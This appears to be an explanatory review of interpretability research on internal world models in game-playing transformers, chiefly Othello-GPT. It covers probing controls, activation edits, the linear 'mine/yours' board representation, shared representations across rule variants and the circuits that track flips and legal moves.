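# Internal World Models in Game-Playing and Language Models as Evidence of Compact Structure

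## What it means for a model to contain a compact world model

In neural network research, a world model is a network's internal record of the situation behind its data, together with whatever computes and updates that record. For a network trained on written chess games, the data are lists of moves and the situation is the position of the pieces. The network receives only the moves, as sequences of symbols, and training adjusts it until it predicts the next symbol well. Researchers then search its internals for signs of the board. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which was trained on move lists from the board game Othello and contains a record of the discs that researchers can read.

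A model's internal record of a situation has to capture its state, meaning everything that determines what can come next. In chess, the state includes whose turn it is. Two histories that allow exactly the same continuations lead to the same state, however different they look. Researchers who find a record of the state still face the harder question of whether a short procedure or a very long list of special cases produces it.

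### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a game, single moves. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that define its computation) to make that token slightly more probable in the same context, without using any explicit description of a board or city.

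Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. The running total for each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's step in a form that simplifies to

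hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads and mₗ the contribution of its MLP. The last vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything that every layer added, and a final step converts it into probabilities.

Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head computes a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately:

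m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ defines one neuron. In the original design, the function σ sets negative values to zero, so the neuron outputs zero unless the vector h contains a particular pattern. When the neuron fires, it adds its column of W₂ to the stream. A neuron is therefore close to an if–then rule, and a transformer can hold a great many such rules, all adding to the same stream.

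### Two accounts of what prediction teaches

One account is that these networks learn only surface statistics, or which tokens tend to follow which. The simplest such program is an n-gram model, which counts how often each word has followed each run of n−1 words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give "Blockhead" as the extreme case. The philosopher Ned Block imagined this machine in 1981; it imitates intelligence by looking up every response in a gigantic table. The rival account is that a network can also learn a model of the process that produced the data, because in a board game the legal moves depend on the board, and a network that tracks the board will predict them better.

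Beckmann and Queloz point out that the training objective rewards good predictions however the network arrives at them, so it does not determine whether the network memorises examples or learns a compact rule. They emphasise "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. Measures of the network's complexity usually fall at the same point, which suggests that a shorter rule has replaced the stored examples. This is evidence against the view that networks only memorise, but it does not show that large language models replace memorised examples with rules for most of what they learn.

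Good performance cannot settle the dispute either. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table. It would be odd to credit this program with a model of the game. The difference between a table and a model matters because a table cannot predict the board for a sequence it doesn't contain.

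Both accounts can also be true of the same network. Li and colleagues allow that many networks may combine a world model with assorted rules of thumb. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the competence of such networks is often made up of fragments, each reliable in its own region, with few general principles connecting them. So the useful evidence is about particular networks on particular tasks, and it has to come from inside those networks.

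### Reading the state with a probe

A probe is a much smaller model that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They run the network on many inputs whose state they already know, save the residual stream h at some layer, fit a function that predicts a chosen fact from h, and test it on new inputs. A linear probe uses a weighted sum. For a quantity such as latitude, it predicts w·h + b. For a choice among options, such as which piece is on a square, it computes one score per option from Wh + b and picks the highest. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of neurons in between, W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, so it can recover information that a linear probe misses.

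A probe can compute something that the network never computed itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave probes a control task with random labels that a probe could learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low, which is a good reason to trust linear probes more.

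Linear probes have their own way of misleading. A probe trained to find a word's grammatical category may mostly pick up which word it is, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns, and get the category right as a by-product. More generally, the input may already give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe score with a floor, the accuracy that easily available information allows without the computation in question, and a ceiling, the best that the full input allows:

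share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's examples, probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only short runs of text from the conversation, and none of the activations, reached 0.92 to 0.98. The probes may have found something the chatbot had inferred about its user, but their scores are not evidence of that. The floor set by such a classifier depends on which information counts as easily available, so Garg recommends deciding this before looking at the probe's score.

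A related error is to credit training with information that an untrained network would also contain. Even random layers pass on a good deal of information about the input, so researchers train the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights as a baseline. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, made this comparison for a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of street intersections with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.988 in the trained network and 0.534 in the random one. Training made a large difference, though a smaller one than the 0.988 alone would suggest.

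None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues describe the simplest case in which it would not, where the activations have two parts, the state is stored in the first, and the later layers take input only from the second. A probe would read the state perfectly even though the state would have no effect on the output. Something similar happens in practice. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model had picked the wrong answer from roughly fifty candidates, a linear probe on its last layer still found the right one 73.9% of the time.

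### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a network uses a record by changing the record and watching the output, which is called an intervention. One common form adds a direction v to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and v may come from a probe's weights. Li and colleagues describe an early example from 2017, in which Alec Radford and colleagues studied a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

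Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In the textbook example that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give, the first prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the second about the Colosseum. Researchers copy one component's activation from the first run into the second and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers:

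effect = (P_patched − P_second) / (P_first − P_second)

A value near 1 means that this one component carried enough to restore the answer.

Ablation removes part of a network's internal activity, typically by replacing an activation with zero or its average. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and deleted the directions those probes relied on. Deleting a property that was easy to probe sometimes did little harm to the model's word predictions. This may not mean the property was unused, because networks often have several pathways to the same output, and another can compensate for the missing one. When ablation does change the output, the removed part may still be only one of several influences on it. The sentiment neuron, for example, plainly affected the text but did not determine the next character.

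### Four questions, and a counter on a line

Arguments about world models often run together four questions that need different evidence.

1. Can the state be read out? A probe answers this, provided it beats the floor and the random network.
2. Does the network use it? Interventions answer this.
3. Does the network treat the same state the same way however it was reached? Here researchers compare its outputs after different histories that end in one state.
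4. Does something with a short description compute the record? For this they have to take apart the layers that produce it.

An invented example shows how a network could pass the first two tests and fail the others. A counter starts on the third of five squares in a row, facing right. The data are strings built from two tokens, S (step one square forward) and T (turn around). The counter can't leave the row, so only T can follow when it is on an end square facing outward. The state is the counter's square and direction, so there are ten possible states. From the 987 legal strings of one to ten tokens, the network learns which tokens may come next.

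Suppose the model ends up with one neuron per string. Each neuron fires for its own string and adds one of ten directions, one per state, to the residual stream. The last layer takes that direction as its only input and rules out S in the two states that face an edge. Twenty of the neurons add the wrong direction.

A linear probe on this network identifies the correct state for 967 of the 987 strings, or 98%. A weighted sum of the raw tokens could not identify the square, because S moves the counter right or left depending on how many turns came before it. Interventions also have the predicted effect. For example, replacing the direction for "square 5, facing right" with the one for "square 4, facing right" makes the network start to allow a step.

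SS and TTSS both leave the counter on square 5, facing right. If one of the faulty neurons handles TTSS and adds the direction for square 4, the network forbids a step after SS but allows one after TTSS, so it fails the third question. It fails the fourth because it computes with 987 unrelated rules and has none for a string of eleven tokens. Covering longer strings would take roughly 80% more rules for each extra token. A short procedure handles strings of any length by storing a square and a direction, reversing the direction at every T, and moving one square in that direction at every S.

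The last two questions can also have different answers. If the twenty faulty neurons were repaired, the network would treat every state consistently for strings of up to ten tokens, but it would still do so by listing every case. A network that applied the short procedure to only the last eight tokens, as though the counter had started from square 3 just before them, would have a short description but get many longer strings wrong.

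Real networks rarely store one rule per input. A more likely alternative to a single procedure is a bag of heuristics, a large number of local rules whose outputs the network adds up. Each rule is often right but does not follow from the full state. For example, the rule "a step may follow a turn" holds for 487 of the 547 strings in the set that end in a turn, but it fails after SSTT, where the second turn leaves the counter facing the edge again. The residual stream suits this arrangement because it is already a sum, and enough overlapping rules could score close to perfectly on ordinary data.

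### How short is the shortest account?

Informally, a computation is compact if its shortest adequate description is much shorter than a list of the cases it handles. Freeborn, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, similarly counts a pattern in data as real only if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "adequate". An adequate account of a network's computation has to predict what happens when the input or the network is changed, as well as the outputs on the training strings. The short procedure for the counter, plus a list of twenty exceptions, predicts every output of the 987-neuron network on the strings it learned from, but it is wrong about how the network computes them. Two experiments would show this. One is to supply an eleventh token. The other is to ablate a single neuron,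 which here spoils one string and leaves the other 986 unchanged, whereas damage to a mechanism that stored a square and a direction would affect many strings.

Researchers can show that a computation is compact by producing a short account of it that passes such tests. If they find only heuristics, they haven't shown that the computation isn't compact, because a shorter account may still exist that nobody has thought of.

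Finally, a computation that is not compact can produce a compact representation. The counter network represents ten states with ten directions, but it uses 987 separate rules to produce them. A probe would find the same ten directions if the network had used only two update rules.

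## The board that Othello-GPT represents

Othello-GPT passes the first two of the four tests. Probes can read the board from its activations, and editing this record of the board changes the moves the model predicts. The record is linear, but researchers first concluded that it was nonlinear because they had labelled the discs by colour.

### The game and the network

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Every disc in such a line flips to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player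 with more discs wins.

If letters label the rows and numbers label the columns, black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. If black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6. The occupied squares are easy to work out from a list of moves, because discs are never removed. Their colours are much harder to work out, because a single move can flip discs on the far side of the board and a disc may flip many times in one game.

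Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers to predict the next move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. They trained one version, the synthetic model, on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other, the championship model, on about 140,000 human tournament games.

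| Network | Illegal top predictions | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

To test whether the synthetic model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. This rules out a table of whole games, but the model could still have learned a large collection of local rules, because games with the other three openings contain many similar positions.

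Checking only the top prediction is also a lenient test. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the synthetic model gave to illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but grew with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Passes also cause some errors, since the move list doesn't mark them and the network has to infer whose turn it is. Garg found that the top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% of those just after a pass.

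### The first probes and edits

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to label it black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but were only slightly more accurate on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Nonlinear probes reached an error of 1.7% on the synthetic model. Their error stayed above 25% on the untrained network, so the probes were not computing the board themselves from traces of the moves. The natural conclusion was that training had produced a nonlinear record of the board.

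The researchers then used the nonlinear probe to edit the record. They chose a target board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square, and measured how far the probe's reading p(x) of the activations x was from B′. Ordinary training would adjust the probe to reduce this loss L. Here they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where α sets the size of each step. They edited the latest token's activations at the fourth layer and again at every later layer, because later layers otherwise brought back information about the original board.

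In the opening above, one such edit would turn D5 back to white. White's legal moves would change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No legal game can reach this board, because black's first move must flip a disc.

To score an edit, the researchers took the network's N most probable predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it as errors. Across 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Across 1,000 edits that led to unreachable boards, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6% of the reachable cases and 3% of the unreachable ones contained any errors.

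The stronger evidence comes from boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. When the later layers of Othello-GPT received an internal representation of such a board, they still computed the correct legal moves. A network that had only stored a prediction for each sequence would have none for these boards, so the later layers must apply a more general procedure to the representation.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to map which squares affected a given prediction. In the synthetic model, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, which fits a network that predicts strategic moves. The championship model's record of the board is also less accurate, and Cao and colleagues cite evidence that it does not treat a board reached by different sequences of moves as the same state.

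### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that these methods were too powerful. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes two possible explanations for the results. The network might have stored and used the board in a nonlinear form, or it might have stored something simpler as directions in the residual stream, from which the probe computed the colours. The first explanation would have been evidence against the common working hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted the second, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, expected the first.

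A neuron in layer 5 suggested that Othello-GPT represents discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour. On odd-numbered moves, the neuron seemed to fire when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the current player's own.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on Li and colleagues' synthetic model. The probes labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Their accuracy reached 99.6% in the best layer, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on the same network with the labels black, white and empty.

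The opening move at C5 shows how differently the two sets of labels change. Before the move it is black's turn, so the black disc on D4 is "mine" and the white disc on D5 is "yours". After the move it is white's turn. The disc on D4 is now "yours" although it is still black, while the disc on D5 has turned black and is still "yours". In general, each time the turn changes, every disc that did not flip switches between "mine" and "yours".

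A linear probe for colour can't undo this switching, even if the network also has a direction for whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe would need weights that make

am + bt + c

positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases give a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions.

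A nonlinear probe gets around this with only two neurons. With the function σ that sets negative values to zero,

σ(m + t) + σ(−m − t)

equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned something like this. If so, the complexity was in the probe, which had to combine two simple facts to produce the label that the researchers had asked for.

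The relative labels also suit the task better, because swapping all the colours along with the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. A legal move needs a line of "your" discs with one of "mine" at the far end, and a network that records discs as "mine" and "yours" can use this one rule for both players. If it recorded them as black and white, it would need a rule for each player or an extra step to convert the colours.

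A linear probe's failure is thus evidence only about the labels it was trained on. In a similar example from Sudoku, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on records of solved puzzles and probed it for the digit in each cell. Accuracy levelled off at 80%, which suggested that the network had only a rough record of the grid. They then probed for whether each digit was already present in each row, column and box, which determines whether the digit may go in a cell. Linear probes were perfectly accurate for all 243 combinations. When the researchers edited three of the directions these probes had found, so that the digit the network was about to place counted as already present, its top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

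### Editing the board by adding one vector

The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the probe's direction for a label such as "D5 is mine" and added it to the residual stream at every layer, with no gradient steps. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit, so the simple method worked as well as the elaborate one. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. These results are more convincing than the first edits because the method is more limited. Repeated gradient steps through a flexible probe might push the activations into an unnatural state that happens to give the right output. This is less likely when the edit has a fixed direction and only its strength can vary.

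The network may not rely only on the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, they could sometimes read all the legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the network's representation of the board after move 30 still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors against a baseline of 1.988. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, which the researchers did not identify.

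Smaller networks give a clearer example of a board that a probe can read but the network does not use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read "mine" and "yours" from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized network, where accuracy was roughly 91%. But when the researchers replaced the one-layer network's representation of the board with that of a different board, its predictions did not change to match, as they did in a network with four layers and one head.

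One likely reason is that the only step left after the edit in a one-layer network is turning the residual stream into scores for each move, which is essentially a weighted sum. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination, an opponent's disc next to the square and the player's own beyond it, and a weighted sum of facts about separate squares can't express that. The same reasoning would explain why single-layer edits failed in the last two layers of the full-sized network, since earlier layers have already used the board by then, although probes were near their most accurate there.

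### How much of the score comes from flips

A probe could label many squares correctly without any record of flips, because some squares are still empty and many discs still show the colour they had when placed. In an October 2026 audit, Garg measured a baseline using the board as it would stand if no disc were ever flipped. After the opening at C5, for example, D5 would still be white. A classifier trained on this placement record, without the network's activations, labelled 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, and 81% as mine, theirs or empty. The maximum possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves determine the board.

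| Probe on the synthetic model | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74% | 80% | below the floor |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear probe for colour did worse than a classifier that had no information about flips, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks them. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between that classifier's accuracy and the ceiling. Because the classifier lacks only the information about flips, this result is good evidence that the network's representation of the board includes their effects. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies used, which helps explain why the nonlinear probe scored below the 98% reported earlier.

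The exact share depends on the floor. If the classifier received only the move number and the square's position, the floor would drop to 62% and the same linear probe would recover 96% of the gap. A classifier that used rough rules to guess flips would raise the floor and lower the share. The audit therefore shows that the activations contain much more than the placement of discs, but it can't show whether the network computes the flips exactly or approximates them with many local rules.

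### From 192 directions to squares and labels

The linear probe's description of the board is still rather long. It has a direction of 512 numbers for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, which makes 192 directions and 98,304 numbers. Nothing in this list shows that "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" concern the same square, or that "D5 is mine" and "E5 is mine" share a label.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these connections into the probe. They based it on the tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in a neural network. Each slot in the structure gets one vector and each possible content another, and the network stores the sum of the products of the matching pairs. In Othello the squares are the slots and the labels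 are the contents. The probe first uses a learned linear map M to turn the residual stream h into a small grid of numbers B, and then scores label c on square s:

B = M(h)

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the label. Every square uses the same three label vectors. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, the probe was 99% accurate. It needed 56,582 numbers in total, about 58% of what the linear probe uses.

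Most of that saving is possible without the division into squares and labels. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect which label scores highest, so two directions per square would be enough, and that alone reduces the count to 65,536. The factored probe is about 14% shorter than that. The researchers also shortened the ordinary linear probe with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table of numbers with a smaller one. At the factored probe's size, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 85%, and it needed about one and a half times as many numbers to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, because the researchers trained it at its small size but shortened the linear probe only after training.

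The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence of structure. The probe's design contains no information about which squares are neighbours, but about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. To check whether the probe or the data alone had produced this pattern, Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with random codes for the same boards, and the figure fell to 24%. When they trained the probe on boards with randomly chosen labels, the figure was 3%.

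The researchers could also edit the record by swapping one label vector for another in the grid, with almost no errors even when they changed several squares at once. Their result gives a shorter description of the record but doesn't show how the network produces it, and they do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes with separate vectors for squares and labels.

### One network for two sets of rules

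If a network learned two versions of Othello as two separate models, a description of it would be about twice as long. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this with networks of the same size as Othello-GPT. They trained each one on 40 million games, half from one version and half from another, without marking which was which. Besides the classic game they used three variants:

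- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line flip.
- In DelFlank, players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs leave the board.
- In Iago, the rules are the classic ones, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

Each network mostly represented the board the same way in both of its games. In the network that learned the classic game and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). In the network that learned the classic game and DelFlank, it was about 0.67. Editing the board representation in one game with directions from the other worked nearly as well as using the matching directions, even for DelFlank.

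In Iago the directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03. Rotating the whole set raised the similarity to 0.98, while the best rotation of random directions reached only 0.68. The researchers then estimated a single rotation from the activations of all the layers together. When they gave the network a classic game and applied this rotation at any layer but the last, it predicted the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly. So the network's record of the board hardly depends on which token stands for which square.

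A shared record creates a problem because many sequences are legal in both the classic game and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 4 adds a signal mainly for the squares where the two boards differ, and that one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. They measured the probability the model gave to moves that are legal in only one of the two games. While a sequence could still belong to either game, the classic game's moves received 48% of that probability. Pushing this small circuit one way raised the share to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%.

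Removing the circuit lowered the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115. In this network, a single board and a small correction therefore achieve most of what two separate models would.

DelFlank led to a different solution. Its games soon diverge from classic ones, and only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in classic Othello after ten moves. On sequences that remain legal in both games, probes read the classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network treats these sequences as classic games, which is nearly always correct in its training data, and its representation of the DelFlank board degrades. These experiments cover only pairs of games mixed in equal shares and one size of network, so they don't show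 how a language model would organise thousands of overlapping rule systems.

### Evidence from seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether the result holds beyond one architecture. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral, on Othello games and measured how often the models predicted illegal moves after training on different amounts of data. They also compared the vectors that different models learned for the squares, and mapped which squares had the most similar vectors within a model. They interpret the agreement between models as evidence that all of them learned the board's layout.

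This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The layout is the same in every game, but the state changes with every move, and the study neither probed for the state nor ran its own interventions. Neighbouring squares could also have similar vectors because of surface statistics, since moves near each other on the board tend to occur in similar contexts. The study compared models trained on only 20,000 games, a thousandth of the number used to train the synthetic model. The strongest evidence that a network tracks the discs therefore still comes from small transformers of nearly the same design, and much of it from the one synthetic model that Li and colleagues released.

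## How Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves

Othello-GPT builds its record of the board in stages. In the first layer, attention heads collect the squares played so far. Over the next few layers, more heads and neurons compute which player owns each disc, partly through local rules that are sometimes wrong. Neurons in the later layers detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. Researchers have traced some of these steps to single neurons, but it is still unclear whether the rules form an algorithm or only a collection of separate heuristics.

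By convention, the eight layers are numbered 0 to 7. Each has eight attention heads and 2,048 neurons, for 16,384 neurons in all. Nearly all of this work concerns the synthetic model.

### Which squares are occupied

Apart from the four centre squares, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the move list. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention heads in layer 0 pass this information to the current token. When a head attends to the move A4, it adds a vector to the current token's residual stream that points roughly opposite to a linear probe's direction for "A4 is empty". Across the 60 playable squares, the average cosine similarity between the two was −0.86. A linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads ran and 98.9% just after, when no neuron had yet contributed.

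*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from a 2024 project to reverse-engineer the network, describes a "move detector" neuron in layer 0 for each playable square, which fires only when a player has just moved there. These neurons look redundant, because the token already identifies the latest move. The note suggests that they exist because the network had spare capacity. One attention head retrieves the square played one move earlier, another retrieves the square played two moves earlier, and others attend to all the earlier moves of one player.

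Sixty neurons and several attention heads carry out this part of the computation, but a short description, "mark every square whose token has appeared," predicts what nearly all of them do.

### Carrying colours forward

The colours are harder because discs flip. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also records which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for "flipped" reached an F1 score of 0.97 in its best layer. (F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc from the network's activations, its predictions changed to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the intervention.

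A transformer with eight layers can't use a record of flips to update a stored board sixty times, once after each move, so it must use the flips in some other way. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, Jim Maar proposes that attention heads copy each disc's colour from several earlier moves at once. The result is roughly an average that gives more weight to recent moves and to moves on which the disc flipped, so it tends towards the colour the disc had after its last flip.

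In one of Maar's examples, black flipped the disc on D3 at move 16, but two moves later the network's early layers still represented it as white. At move 19, the attention heads in layer 1 corrected the error, apparently because they weighted the flip at move 16 heavily. A neuron in the same layer then marked D3 as flipped again, since the latest move had trapped it.

To test the proposal, Maar removed everything from the heads' input except the average residual stream and the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". The colours that a probe read from the heads' output matched those from the intact network 82% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. With only the "flipped" direction, they matched 77% of the time. Guessing between two colours would match about half the time, so the proposal explains much of what the heads do, though Maar considers it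 a rough approximation.

The weights in this average hardly depend on the game. Over 200 games, how far back each head attended varied very little. The heads therefore apply a fairly uniform procedure, although different heads handle different regions of the board.

### A local rule and its misfires

Attention can carry old colours forward, but the network also has to work out what the latest move flipped. Another note from the 2024 project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule that contributes to this. It runs down column 4 from the top edge of the board:

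If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The label is "yours" because any disc that flips now belongs to the player who has just moved.

Neuron 421 in layer 1 applies the rule. The move detector for A4 activates this neuron, and neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses it if B4 is empty. When B4 appears earlier in the move list, three attention heads switch off neuron 377, so neuron 421 can fire. The note does not trace the corresponding check for C4.

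The rule ignores the colours of B4 and C4, although they determine which discs flip. In the project's 50 test games, neuron 421 did not fire in the six where B4 or C4 was empty. It fired in the other 44, and its effect was correct for both squares in 37 of them. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two discs still belonged to the player about to move, and the neuron pushed the model's representation of that disc towards the wrong label. Later layers corrected the error in all seven games, with the probe settling on the correct label by layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four and layer 4 in two.

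The rule is therefore a heuristic and only a small part of the computation. The note starts from a single case, in which the network's label for C4 changed between layers 0 and 1, and estimates that the rule accounts for 20–25% of that change. Two other neurons that push squares below A4 towards "yours" supplied another 30% of what the layer's neurons contributed.

Other evidence from the project also fits the idea that many such rules add up. When the researchers tracked the probe's reading of each square through the layers, it often rose and fell several times before settling around layer 5, as it would if rules with different errors partly cancelled each other. But they used a probe trained on layer 6 throughout, so some of the movement in earlier layers could come from the probe.

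Maar tested a stricter hypothesis, that particular neurons carry out exact flip rules. Each rule specified an end disc, a direction and the number of discs to flip between the end disc and the new one. Maar assigned a neuron to a rule based on how much more it fired when the rule applied. For each move, Maar kept the outputs of neurons assigned to the rules that applied and replaced every other neuron's output with its average. If the hypothesis were right, the unchanged neurons should still have flipped the correct discs. They did no better than when Maar replaced every neuron's output with its average, except in later layers, where the method left many neurons unchanged.

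Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. The test covered only one family of rules, the criterion for assigning neurons was loose, and Maar does not rule out a bug in the code. The result is also better evidence about exact rules than about approximate ones. If the network computes which discs flip by adding up rough estimates and then correcting them, keeping only the neurons for exact rules would remove many of the corrections.

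The network tracks flips accurately, however it computes them. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, and paired each with another legal move from the same position that didn't flip that disc. They ran the network on both versions and probed layer 5 for who owned the disc. The probe's odds for the disc's owner differed between the two versions by a factor of about a million.

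### One line that generates 960 patterns

Once the network has the board, it has to find the legal moves. Take an empty square s and a direction d with n squares beyond s before the edge. A move at s is legal if, in at least one direction and for some k from 1 to n − 1,

s + d, …, s + kd are all "yours" and s + (k + 1)d is "mine".

Each choice of square s, direction and k is one pattern, so a direction with n squares beyond s has n − 1 patterns if n is at least 2, and none otherwise. For example, seven squares lie beyond A1 along row A, so that direction has six patterns. The first has an opponent's disc on A2 and the player's own on A3, and the sixth has opponent's discs from A2 to A7 and the player's own on A8.

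From left to right, the eight squares in a row have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 squares beyond them, which gives 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 patterns. The opposite direction gives another 21. The eight rows and eight columns have 336 patterns each, and the diagonals have 364, for a total of 1,036. The four centre squares account for 76 of these, but they are never empty, so only 960 can occur in a game. Each playable square has between 15 and 18 patterns. These patterns also determine which discs flip, because a move at s flips exactly the k discs in every pattern present there.

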